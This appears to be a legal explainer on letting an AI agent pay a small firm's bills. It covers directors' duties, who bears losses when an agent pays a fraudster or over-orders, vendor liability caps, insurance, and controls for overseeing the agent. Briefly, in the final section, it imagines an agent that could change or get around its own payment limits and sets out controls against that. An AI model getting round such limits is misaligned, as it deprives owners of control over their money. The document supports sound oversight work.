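The owner can take power back without waiting for a loss. In April 2026 a Delaware court upheld the dismissal of a highly successful chief executive at the supermarket chain Market Basket. Hogan Lovells' *Board authority prevails over performance in CEO removal* explains that directors may act on credible risks before any harm occurs. An agent that saved the firm money all year but lied about a reconciliation would give the owner a similar reason to act.

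### When courts defer to directors

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors' informed decisions made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. According to the Trados opinion, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a court applying the rule asks only whether the decision was one logical way of pursuing the company's aims.

An owner's decision to use a payment agent can meet this test. Suppose the owner compares several products, tries one on last year's invoices, sets limits and starts with small bills. If the agent then sends $45,000 to a fraudster, a court would probably not ask whether a better owner would have chosen another product.

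An individual payment by the agent differs from the policy that allowed it, because no director decided to make the payment. In Aronson v. Lewis (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule does not protect directors who have abdicated their functions or whose failure to act was not a conscious decision. The owner can therefore defend the policy of letting an agent pay certain bills, but can't claim to have exercised judgment over each bill. An owner who connected the agent to the bank account without thinking about limits may not have much of a policy to defend.

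Section 141(e) offers a second defence, fully protecting directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors may also rely on information from "any other person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

An AI agent is not legally a person, so a director who relies directly on its advice may not have this protection. The director may still have an argument if the agent keeps the books, since these are arguably the company's records whoever or whatever made the entries. The same may be true if a bookkeeper uses AI to prepare a report, checks it and presents it to the owner, since the bookkeeper is plainly an employee. But the section protects directors who use information in performing their duties, and does not address letting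 the source of that information decide for them.

### The duty of oversight

Directors must monitor the decisions they delegate. The duty of oversight, which comes from the 1996 Caremark case, requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to act on its warnings. Directors can breach this duty by having no reporting system or by consciously ignoring the one they have. Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness.

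In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the directors of the bank AmSouth escaped liability because they had set up a reasonable programme to catch suspicious transactions, even though the bank had failed to report some and paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people. The court let a stockholder's claim go ahead because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk an ice cream company faces.

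In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera applies these cases to AI and argues that the legal standard stays the same, but that AI changes how directors prove their good faith. If an AI does the monitoring, a risk it misses produces no warning for the board to ignore. Directors therefore have to look for signs that the monitoring itself has failed. For example, if an agent that used to flag ten invoices a month suddenly flags none, the suppliers may have become more careful, or the agent may have stopped checking. An owner who also receives complaints about unpaid bills and does nothing for months is in a worse legal position than one who had no reason to suspect a problem.

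This duty requires less than good financial practice. Courts have mostly applied it to law-breaking and danger to the public. In the Citigroup case of 2009, a Delaware judge refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee the bank's losses on subprime mortgages, because taking business risks is part of their job. Losing money to a fake invoice looks more like the Citigroup case than the Blue Bell case. An AI agent that repeatedly paid a supplier under government sanctions would be closer to the cases on law-breaking.

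A Delaware court held in the McDonald's litigation that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, which would include a finance chief who supervises a payment agent.

### British and Australian law

British law is more direct about this duty, as section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They do not breach it by following an agreement the company has properly made that restricts their future discretion, or by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. The minimum standard is based on what anyone doing that director's job should know, and it is higher for a director who knows more. An owner who used to be an accountant would therefore have less excuse for missing an obvious error in the agent's books.

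British directors may delegate functions and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise the work. A court held this when it disqualified several former directors of Barings Bank from running companies, after the trader Nick Leeson brought down the bank in 1995 with losses of £827 million. Barings had also broken the rule on segregation of duties, because Leeson controlled both the trading and the settlement of trades in Singapore.

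It is less clear whether a British company can formally delegate to software. The standard constitution for small private companies lets directors delegate their powers to a "person or committee", and an AI agent is neither. Australian law raises the same difficulty, which *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) examines in detail. Bell is the Chief Justice of New South Wales, but this was a lecture and does not bind any court.

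Section 198D of Australia's Corporations Act lets directors delegate powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Bell concludes that there is no power to delegate to AI. Under section 190, directors are responsible for a human delegate's acts as if the acts were their own, unless they reasonably believed the delegate was reliable and competent and would respect directors' duties. Bell leaves open what happens if an employee accepts a delegated task and lets an AI do it. A court might treat that as delegation to the AI, in which case the director would lose that defence.

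This probably does not make a payment agent unlawful in Australia or Britain. Companies have long let banks pay the rent automatically each month, and nobody regards the bank's computer as a delegate, because the director has decided on the payments in advance. An agent that pays only bills matching an order is fairly similar. An agent that may choose the suppliers and the amounts makes decisions that its owner has not made, so the lack of a power to delegate matters more. The owner would probably have to defend those choices as their own.

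Australia's business judgment rule protects directors only if they made a judgment, informed themselves about it and rationally believed that it served the company. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use this defence. Relying on an AI's advice is no safer, because section 189 presumes that reliance is reasonable only if the advice comes from people such as employees, professional advisers and fellow directors, and the director has assessed it independently.

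Bell describes a Delaware case in which the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean video-game publisher, wanted to avoid a $250 million payment to the sellers of a studio Krafton had bought. Krafton's legal team warned that dismissing the studio's key employees would not remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. The chief executive turned to ChatGPT, followed almost all its recommendations and later deleted the conversation. In 2026 the court found that Krafton had broken the agreement, and ChatGPT's output served as evidence at the trial. The case concerned a contract, not directors' duties, and a person made every decision. But it suggests that asking an AI will not help a director who has ignored good advice from people.

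### What it means to own a decision

These rules all assume that a director has made a decision. Langenbucher says in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (2024) that directors must "own" their decisions. They may use intuition, calculators and expert advice, but they must make the final judgment themselves.

German courts explicitly require directors to check whether the advice they rely on is plausible. In one case, a company's directors carried out an unlawful increase in its share capital on the advice of a law firm. One of the firm's partners, who sat on the company's supervisory board, had suggested the plan. The directors said they had relied on the lawyers in good faith, but the court held that they should have questioned the advice and compared it with what they knew of the business, which did not require them to become lawyers.

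Langenbucher argues that AI fits neither of the law's existing categories, tools such as spreadsheets and human experts. A spreadsheet does a calculation the board has chosen, so the board is responsible for the result. A human expert can explain why a factor matters and respond when a director doubts it. An AI may base a prediction on thousands of correlations, some of them meaningless, and an explanation that lists the main factors may miss the one that is wrong. A board might suspect that the AI's data does not suit its company but be unable to find out whether that affects the answer.

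How much this matters depends on how much of the decision the AI makes and how far the decision is a business judgment. If a board investigates a new antibiotic because an AI suggested it, the decision is clearly the board's own. A board's choice of a new director is less clearly its own if its members doubt the candidate but assume that the AI knows better.

This argument is much stronger for strategy than for invoices. The owner can check an invoice against an order without understanding how a model works, but no document can show that the agent is right to recommend borrowing $80,000 to open a second warehouse. An owner who can't give their own reasons for that loan has not really decided to take it. Today's language models can answer follow-up questions, which weakens Langenbucher's contrast with human experts, although the reasons the models give may not be the real ones.

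Montagnani and Passador extend the argument using the European Union's AI Act, which requires organisations using certain systems to keep records and have people oversee those systems. Although the Act does not regulate company boards, they argue that these requirements change what courts will regard as good judgment. Courts defer to directors because they assume that directors make decisions themselves. On this view, deference is still justified when an AI helps directors decide, but not when it decides in their place.

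The paper also warns that companies may respond with paperwork. A board could approve an AI policy and collect audit reports but never question a recommendation, like the owner who signs 150 payments without reading them.

The claim is a prediction about how courts will reason, and the paper supports it mainly by analogy with cases about human advisers who had conflicts of interest. The paper concentrates on large and medium-sized companies and says it does not propose new fiduciary duties. However, a blog post by the same scholars, Passador and Montagnani, in *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, calls their two duties of "AI due care" and "AI loyalty oversight" novel. For a small firm, the safer reading is that existing duties require the owner to understand what the agent may do and to question its results.

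### Whether directors may have to use AI

Some scholars see the opposite danger, that directors may be acting carelessly if they refuse to use an AI that finds errors people miss. Bell discusses several versions of this argument. Patrick O'Malley expects courts to ask whether directors used all the AI tools that could have added value to a decision. Florian Möslein suggests that the duty to be informed may become a duty to obtain an AI's predictions. Montagnani and Passador agree that directors might breach their duty by failing to adopt tools that have become standard in their industry.

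Business Law Today compares this with companies that printed road maps and should have noticed the arrival of satellite navigation. The comparison shows that directors must pay attention to technology that threatens their business, but not that they must use it to make their own decisions.

Bell thinks it is too demanding to expect boards to consult all digital information, because they often have to act quickly and need only enough reliable information. Bell also cites Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche's warning about the "tech nirvana fallacy", which means comparing today's imperfect boards with a perfect technology that does not exist.

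Even if such a duty develops, it would not require directors to give an AI the final say, because all these arguments concern information. The invented firm could satisfy them by having an AI compare every invoice with its order and report what it finds, while the owner still decides what to pay. To require the owner to hand over that decision, a court would have to hold that it was grossly negligent for a person to make it at all. That is hard to imagine for a small firm's payments, but it might become easier if agents built up a long record of making far fewer costly mistakes than owners do.

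### A company with no people in it

The requirement for human directors applies to corporations, but the members of an American limited liability company (LLC) can largely design their own system of management in a contract called the operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 and 2015 that this freedom would allow software to run a company by itself.

In Bayern's scheme, a person sets up an LLC whose operating agreement requires it to do whatever a particular program decides. The person then withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members. The LLC is a legal person even though the program is not, so the program can in effect own property and make contracts through the LLC. Some state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern replied that the operating agreement could override this rule, or two LLCs could each become the other's only member.

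Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of AI, disputed this reading of the statutes in 2018. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought such companies were possible but dangerous, because criminals could use them and there would be nobody to punish. LoPucki also doubted that states competing for incorporation fees would change their laws to prevent this. Such a company may also struggle in practice to open a bank account, because banks usually want to identify a person who controls the company first.

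The owner in this example has no reason to leave the firm, so the useful part of Bayern's argument is that an LLC's members can give software more authority than a corporation's directors can. Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement remove all fiduciary duties, but not the basic contractual promise of good faith and fair dealing. An owner who wanted an AI to decide on loans and leases as well as bills would therefore have more legal room in an LLC than in a corporation.

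### A sole owner, outside investors and a firm short of money

The same payment agent can create different legal risks depending on whose money is at stake.

A sole owner of a solvent company has the most freedom. Directors' duties protect the corporation and its stockholders, and here the only stockholder is the person taking the risk. If the agent wastes $900 on a useless service, nobody else can sue the owner for breach of duty. Employees and suppliers can insist on being paid, but under their contracts and employment law.

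Suppose an outside investor buys 30% of the shares. The investor can sue on the company's behalf if the owner abdicates or acts disloyally, so the owner needs a record of why the firm chose the agent and how the agent is supervised. The business judgment rule will usually protect an honest choice, but it would not protect an owner who secretly held shares in the agent's vendor. That owner would have to prove that the deal was fair in both process and price.

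The investor can also demand stronger protection than the law provides. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains that section 122(18) of Delaware's statute now permits many agreements that give stockholders a say in how a company is run. An investor could therefore agree to buy shares only if the company requires a person to approve every payment above $25,000.

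The position changes again when the firm runs short of money. Suppose it has $30,000 left and owes $25,000 to suppliers this week and $22,000 in wages and payroll taxes next week. An agent told to pay each bill when it is due sends the suppliers $25,000. Every bill matches an order and no payment exceeds its limit, but the firm now has only $5,000 for wages and payroll taxes.

Once a Delaware corporation is insolvent, its creditors can sue directors on its behalf. Britain's Supreme Court held in the 2022 Sequana case that directors must consider creditors' interests when they know, or should know, that the company is insolvent or close to it. Australian directors can be personally liable if they let a company take on new debts when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it can't pay. An AI agent that automatically reorders packaging could create such a debt while the owner is trying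 to save the business.

Even correct payments can cause trouble at this stage. An American bankruptcy court may take back money a firm paid to one creditor in the 90 days before filing, or in the year before filing if the creditor was an insider such as the owner. An agent that keeps repaying a loan from the owner on schedule could therefore make the owner look disloyal. Under federal tax law, a person responsible for payroll taxes who wilfully uses the money for other bills can owe those taxes personally.

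Choosing which bills to pay is now one of the company's most important decisions, although each bill is still routine. An owner who took back the final say at this point could much more easily show that someone had weighed the creditors' interests.

### Whether any law requires a signature

None of the main EU or US laws on human oversight or financial controls generally requires a person to approve each payment a company makes to its suppliers from its own money.

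The wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring that a person have the final say. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, disregard or override their output, and stop them. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers matters such as hiring and judging an individual's creditworthiness. It does not include paying a packaging bill, though it might include deciding which employees deserve a bonus.

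Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not normally require someone to approve each decision in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters evidently chose to require sign-off only for a very sensitive use.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract, but in those cases the person can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

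This right belongs to individuals, so a self-employed designer has it but the packaging company does not. If an agent refused to pay the designer's only invoice of the month, the designer might argue that the effect was significant. If the right applied, it could be enough for a person to review the refusal when the designer complained. The owner would not have to sign the invoices that the agent paid.

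American public companies face stricter rules on money. Since 1977, federal securities law has required them to maintain accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A specific authorisation resembles sign-off on one payment, while a general authorisation works like a limit, covering a class of payments such as bills under $1,000 that match an order. Managers may use either, provided the controls are adequate. Companies must also compare their records with their actual assets at reasonable intervals.

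Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its financial reports, and management must assess its controls over financial reporting every year. For many larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine those controls. A company would find it difficult to defend an AI agent that can both pay suppliers and change the records in such an examination, even though no rule specifically forbids one. These requirements do not generally apply to a private 12-person firm, though its bank, lender or own constitution may require a second signature.

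Human approval does not automatically satisfy the American rules either. In 2018 the SEC reported on nine public companies that had lost nearly $100 million because employees sent money to criminals posing as executives or suppliers by email. The SEC brought no charges, but it warned public companies to consider such frauds when designing their controls. It also noted that some of the employees had not understood their companies' existing controls.

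## Who bears the loss when an AI pays wrongly

Suppose the invented firm orders $20,000 of printed boxes for the holiday season. The supplier emails a genuine invoice, but a criminal who has broken into its email account changes the bank details before the invoice arrives. The firm's AI agent accepts the new details and wires the money, about 11% of the firm's cash, to the criminal. The boxes arrive on time, and a month later the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

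The criminal has a legal duty to return the money but has probably emptied the account by then. The supplier can generally still demand its $20,000, because paying a stranger does not settle a debt, but it may have to share the loss if its own poor security let the criminal in. In 2018 a federal appeals court heard the case of a car dealer that had sent more than $700,000 for 20 vehicles to a hacker who was using the selling dealer's email. The court sent the case back for a trial on how far each dealer's carelessness had contributed to the loss. A firm would be in a weak position at such a trial if its agent had accepted new bank details and nobody had phoned the supplier.

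Money is much easier to recover from an honest payee. If the agent had paid the real supplier twice, the firm could sue for the second $20,000. The main exception is money the firm owed. In 2020 Citibank accidentally sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, although three people had approved the transfer. A trial court let some of the lenders keep about $500 million, but an appeals court reversed that in 2022, partly because the loan was not yet due. A supplier could therefore probably keep an overdue $20,000 that the agent paid, even if the owner had wanted to hold it back for wages.

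### When an agent's order binds the firm

The dispute is different if the agent also chose the purchase. Suppose the owner wanted $2,000 worth of boxes, but the agent ordered and paid for $20,000 worth, and an honest seller delivered them all. Unless the seller agrees to take them back, the firm has to show that the order did not bind it.

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law whose section 14 covers contracts made by software. Under Minnesota's version, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. A company therefore can't escape an order its software placed merely because nobody at the firm saw it. But section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law and does not deal with orders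 an agent places by mistake.

Courts may fill that gap with the law on human agents. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes two doctrines that could help the seller. Under apparent authority, a company answers for an agent if the company's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent could act for it. A seller who has already filled ten of the agent's orders could make this argument about the eleventh. Under ratification, a court may treat a company as having authorised an unauthorised act if the company knowingly accepts the benefits. If the owner discovers the mistake and starts using the boxes anyway, the company will find it hard to reject the order later.

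A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded a customer $650.88 in damages in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). The airline's chatbot had said that the customer could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, but another page of the airline's website contradicted this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

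*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned bad advice rather than a payment, and Sookman (2024) notes that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI. Sookman also cites an older American case, closer to the order for boxes, in which a court held an insurance company to a policy its computer had renewed.

### Contracts at an absurd price

A contract made by software may be binding even at a ridiculous price. In Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court considered 13 trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Legal Wires reports that Quoine had failed to update critical systems, and that the trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. At that markup, the invented firm would pay $20,000 for $80 worth of boxes. Quoine cancelled the trades when it noticed, but the court held that it had no right to.

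A court can sometimes undo a contract if one side knew that the other was making a serious mistake. Nobody at B2C2, the trading company that profited, knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority considered what its programmer knew. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), it would have been enough if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that only knowledge up to the moment of the contract mattered, so an urgent email the programmer sent the next morning about a "database breakdown" did not count.

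This test suits a trading program much better than an AI agent. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same result, so its programmer had effectively decided in advance what it would do. The developer of a language model has never thought about the firm's boxes, and the owner may not have thought about this order either. A court might do better to ask what the seller knew. If someone at the seller noticed that the order was ten times the usual size and hurried to ship it, the firm would have a stronger case.

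### Rulings on AI agents in 2026

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* reports that on 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity. The court held that the user was the one entering Amazon's computers, because the assistant worked through the browser on the user's own machine and was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

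The decision suggests that courts will attribute an agent's acts to whoever uses it, but it is weak evidence about who would bear a $20,000 loss. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court as saying it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for carelessness. According to ZwillGen, it found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

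In 2026, a court in Hamm, Germany, held two doctors responsible for a chatbot's false claim that they were specialists. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal. Similarly, under AB 316, a 2025 California statute, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The box seller could use this law against the firm, and the firm could use it against the agent's vendor. Either defendant could still argue that it did not cause the loss or that someone else was also at fault.

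### Why the bank can usually refuse to pay

In the original example, the owner will probably ask the bank to refund the wire that went to the criminal. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs such refunds. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4A-202*, whose wording is much the same in other states, treats a payment order as the firm's own if the firm authorised it. The owner gave the agent a login to pay suppliers, and the agent used it for that purpose, so the bank carried out a genuine order even though the firm was wrong about who owned the account.

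The bank may not be liable even if the agent disobeyed the owner, for example by exceeding a $1,000 payment limit. Most business customers agree with their bank on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. An agent with valid credentials will always pass this procedure, however foolish the order. The order then counts as the firm's "whether or not authorized" if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith.

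The firm can avoid the loss in only one narrow case. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* lets a customer recover an unauthorised payment if it proves that nobody it had entrusted with payment duties caused the order, directly or indirectly. It must also prove that the order did not come from someone who got into its payment systems or obtained the login details from a source it controlled, even if the customer was not at fault. An owner might argue that no such person caused the payment, because an AI agent is not a person. A court would probably reply that the owner caused it indirectly by connecting the agent to the account.

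A written restriction given to the bank can change who bears the loss. Under section 4A-202, the bank must also show that it complied with any written instruction limiting which orders it may accept. If the owner had told the bank in writing to reject any order above $1,000 from the agent's login, and the bank sent the unauthorised $20,000 anyway, the bank could not rely on its security procedure. The instruction must reach the bank in time and be consistent with the customer's agreement. The same limit written only in the agent's prompt gives the firm no claim against the bank.

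Customers who refuse stronger security can also lose their protection. In 2010 criminals sent $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that had declined its bank's offer to require two people to approve each transfer. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank in 2014. According to The Arizona Banker (2014), the court rejected Choice's argument that a reasonable procedure had to include a person reviewing every payment. An owner who turns off two-person approval so that an AI agent can pay alone may be taking the same risk.

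The $20,000 would also be hard to recover from the bank that received it. The invoice named the packaging supplier, but the account belonged to someone else. Under Article 4A, the receiving bank may generally rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number do not match. In 2025 another federal appeals court applied this rule in a case brought by a building-products company that criminals had tricked into sending about $559,000 to an account at a credit union. The company had won at trial, but the appeals court reversed the judgment because the company had not proved that the credit union knew of the mismatch.

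### Consumers and very small British firms

American consumers have more protection than businesses, but it might cover less than they expect when they use an agent. Under federal rules, a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer usually loses no more than $50. However, Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that a transfer is presumed authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the transfer went beyond what the consumer intended. Consumers who pay by credit card can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss.

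British law extends much of its consumer protection to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten workers and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse consumers, microenterprises and small charities that criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent.

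With 12 employees, the invented firm would be too large to qualify. It could qualify if it had nine employees and was small enough financially, and $20,000 is well below the ceiling, but it is unclear whether the rules would cover a payment when the criminal had deceived only an AI agent. In July 2026 the British government asked whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for agents' payments, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says there is no guidance on who would be responsible if an agent paid the wrong merchant.

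### What the vendor has promised

The company that sold the agent will usually have a contract that limits how much it owes, even if the agent ignored a clear instruction. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance-industry report that found 12 months of fees to be the standard cap in vendors' contracts. Under that cap, if the invented firm paid $100 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $1,200 of the $20,000, even if it won its case. Vendors often also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses.

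Vendors can reasonably defend these caps. A vendor that charges $1,200 a year can't insure every customer's bank balance at that price, and it doesn't control what customers connect the agent to. But the cap means the vendor loses little if its agent pays the wrong person, so customers can't count on financial pressure to make the agent safer. A large customer may negotiate a higher cap, but a 12-person firm will normally have to accept the standard terms.

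The firm must first prove that the vendor was at fault. Goodwin's lawyers expect courts to decide these disputes case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In their example, an agent books a trip that meets all the user's stated requirements but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags between flights. The user never said the connection had to be long enough to make, because nobody would think to. Similarly, the owner may never have told the agent to distrust new bank details.

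Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that who bears the loss will often depend on who can prove what happened. This puts a small firm at a disadvantage if the vendor holds the only complete log of what the agent read and did. Luitel points out that Google's payment protocol creates records that are useful in a dispute but does not specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence.

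### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would give agents' users some rights to these records. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require large online platforms to let a user's chosen agent use their services on the same terms as the user. Companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

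The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require an agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. The agent would also have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. No contract could waive or limit these duties. The draft would also treat users who run their own agents as providers, so a firm that built its own shopping agent might have to register.

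The draft bill would probably do little about the $20,000. It covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it would not apply to an emailed invoice paid through a small bank. The FTC would enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority.

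The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it, and it has not become law. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it.

### What insurance covers

A small firm may already have insurance against some kinds of payment fraud, but the wording usually assumes that a person made the payment.

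| Type of cover | Main purpose | Likely difficulty with the $20,000 wire |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud, in a crime policy | Theft carried out by computer | The firm's own agent sent the money |
| Social engineering fraud, often an optional extra | Payments made after an impostor deceives an employee | An AI agent may not count as an employee, and the limit may be low |
| General liability | Injury or damage to other people | The firm lost its own money |
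| Insurance for AI failures | Losses when an AI system performs badly | Some policies cover only claims by other people |

Even without AI, courts have disagreed about whether computer fraud insurance covers payments a company was tricked into making. The oil company Apache lost about $2.4 million after criminals posing as a supplier gave it new bank details. In 2016 a federal appeals court denied its claim because the fraudulent email was only one part of a scheme that led Apache to make the payments itself. Two years later, another appeals court made an insurer cover a Michigan toolmaker's loss of about $834,000 in a similar fraud.

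Social engineering cover deals with this kind of fraud more directly, but some policies require the firm to verify a change of bank details by phone. The firm's claim for $20,000 could fail because nobody called the supplier, even if the insurer accepted that an AI could be deceived in the relevant sense.

Insurers are also starting to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. An owner could therefore lose cover for a lawsuit about the agent even though the policy still covers other management mistakes.

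*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, which would build insurance into the payment. Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies published it in April. An AI provider would have to post collateral before its agent could use a customer's money. A third party could also charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer if the agent failed. For an ordinary task such as writing a report, the system would hold the provider's fee until someone verified the work.

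Unlike a 12-month liability cap, this arrangement could cover the whole $20,000. But the researchers acknowledge that it depends on estimating accurately how often agents fail. Early premiums might also be high because of the risk from shared flaws.

### When the owner has to pay personally

If nobody else pays, the company bears the loss. Its owner usually does not, because a corporation or an LLC is legally separate from its owners, so the supplier can claim the $20,000 only from the firm. The owner may still have to pay under a personal guarantee, which banks often require for a small firm's loan or credit card.

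Unpaid payroll taxes are another major exception. An American employer withholds income tax and the employees' share of Social Security and Medicare taxes from wages and sends them to the government. If the company doesn't send the withheld money, Section 6672 of the Internal Revenue Code lets the IRS charge responsible individuals a penalty equal to the full unpaid amount. If the invented firm failed to pay $12,000 it had withheld and $5,000 for its own share of the taxes, a responsible individual could owe the $12,000, and personal bankruptcy would not normally cancel the debt.

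The IRS must consider who was responsible for paying the taxes and whether they wilfully failed to do so. Responsibility depends on real control over which bills the company pays. The owner is usually responsible, and a bookkeeper with the authority to choose between creditors may be too. Giving the task to an employee does not end the owner's responsibility, and there is little reason to think that giving it to an AI agent would.

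A person generally acts "wilfully" if they knew the taxes were unpaid and let the company pay someone else first. Recklessly ignoring an obvious risk that the taxes were unpaid can also be enough. The person need not have planned to cheat the government.

Suppose the $20,000 wire included the $12,000 the firm had set aside for payroll taxes. The owner did not know about the fraud, so the loss would probably not be wilful, but the firm would still owe the taxes. If the owner discovers the loss on Friday and lets the agent use the next customer's payment to pay suppliers on Monday, the IRS has a much stronger case for collecting the $12,000 from the owner.

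## Conditions and controls for a small firm

When an agent pays the wrong person, the bank, the vendor and the insurer can often refuse to cover the loss, so a small firm has to limit the damage in advance. Its owner could reasonably give an AI agent the final say over some payments under five conditions:

- The firm could survive the largest loss the agent can cause.
- Someone will notice a wrong payment while there is still time to act.
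- The agent cannot change or get around its own limits.
- One named person is responsible for the agent.
- The firm has tested a way to stop the agent and pay its bills without it.

A more accurate agent makes losses rarer, but all of these conditions are still necessary. Suppose only the owner and a part-time bookkeeper do office work at the invented firm.

**A loss the firm can survive.** The owner should compare the possible loss with the cash that will remain after the next wages and taxes, not with the whole bank balance. The firm could absorb a $15,000 loss when it has $180,000. In a month when it has $30,000 and owes $22,000 in wages and payroll taxes, the same loss would leave it unable to pay its staff. The owner therefore has to lower the agent's limits when the firm has less cash.

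**Errors found in time.** A weekly check only just meets the deadline of five banking days for reversing a mistaken ACH transfer. Fraud requires faster action. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a team that helps banks freeze stolen money handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. A typical victim will probably recover a smaller share, because many people report a theft too late and freezing money does not return it to its owner. A small firm can turn on bank alerts for every outgoing payment. The alerts should go to the owner's phone, not to a mailbox the agent manages.

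**Limits the agent cannot change.** The owner should keep the administrator's login and give the agent a separate one that cannot change limits or add payees. Some bank customers have instead shared their own usernames and passwords with agents, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. An agent with the owner's password may have all the owner's powers, and the bank may be unable to tell the two apart. Several large American banks now restrict outside agents. If the firm's bank does not offer a separate login with its own limits, the agent can still prepare payments for the owner to release.

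**Each alert should go to a named person.** If alerts go to everyone, each person may assume that somebody else is reading them. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) proposes that every payment on hold should have a responsible person, a deputy and a deadline. If the deadline passes, the case goes to someone else, but the payment stays on hold. In the invented firm, the owner would be responsible and the bookkeeper would be the deputy, who could stop the agent but not pay anyone. A mistaken stop usually just makes a few bills late, so the firm can safely let more people stop the agent than make payments.

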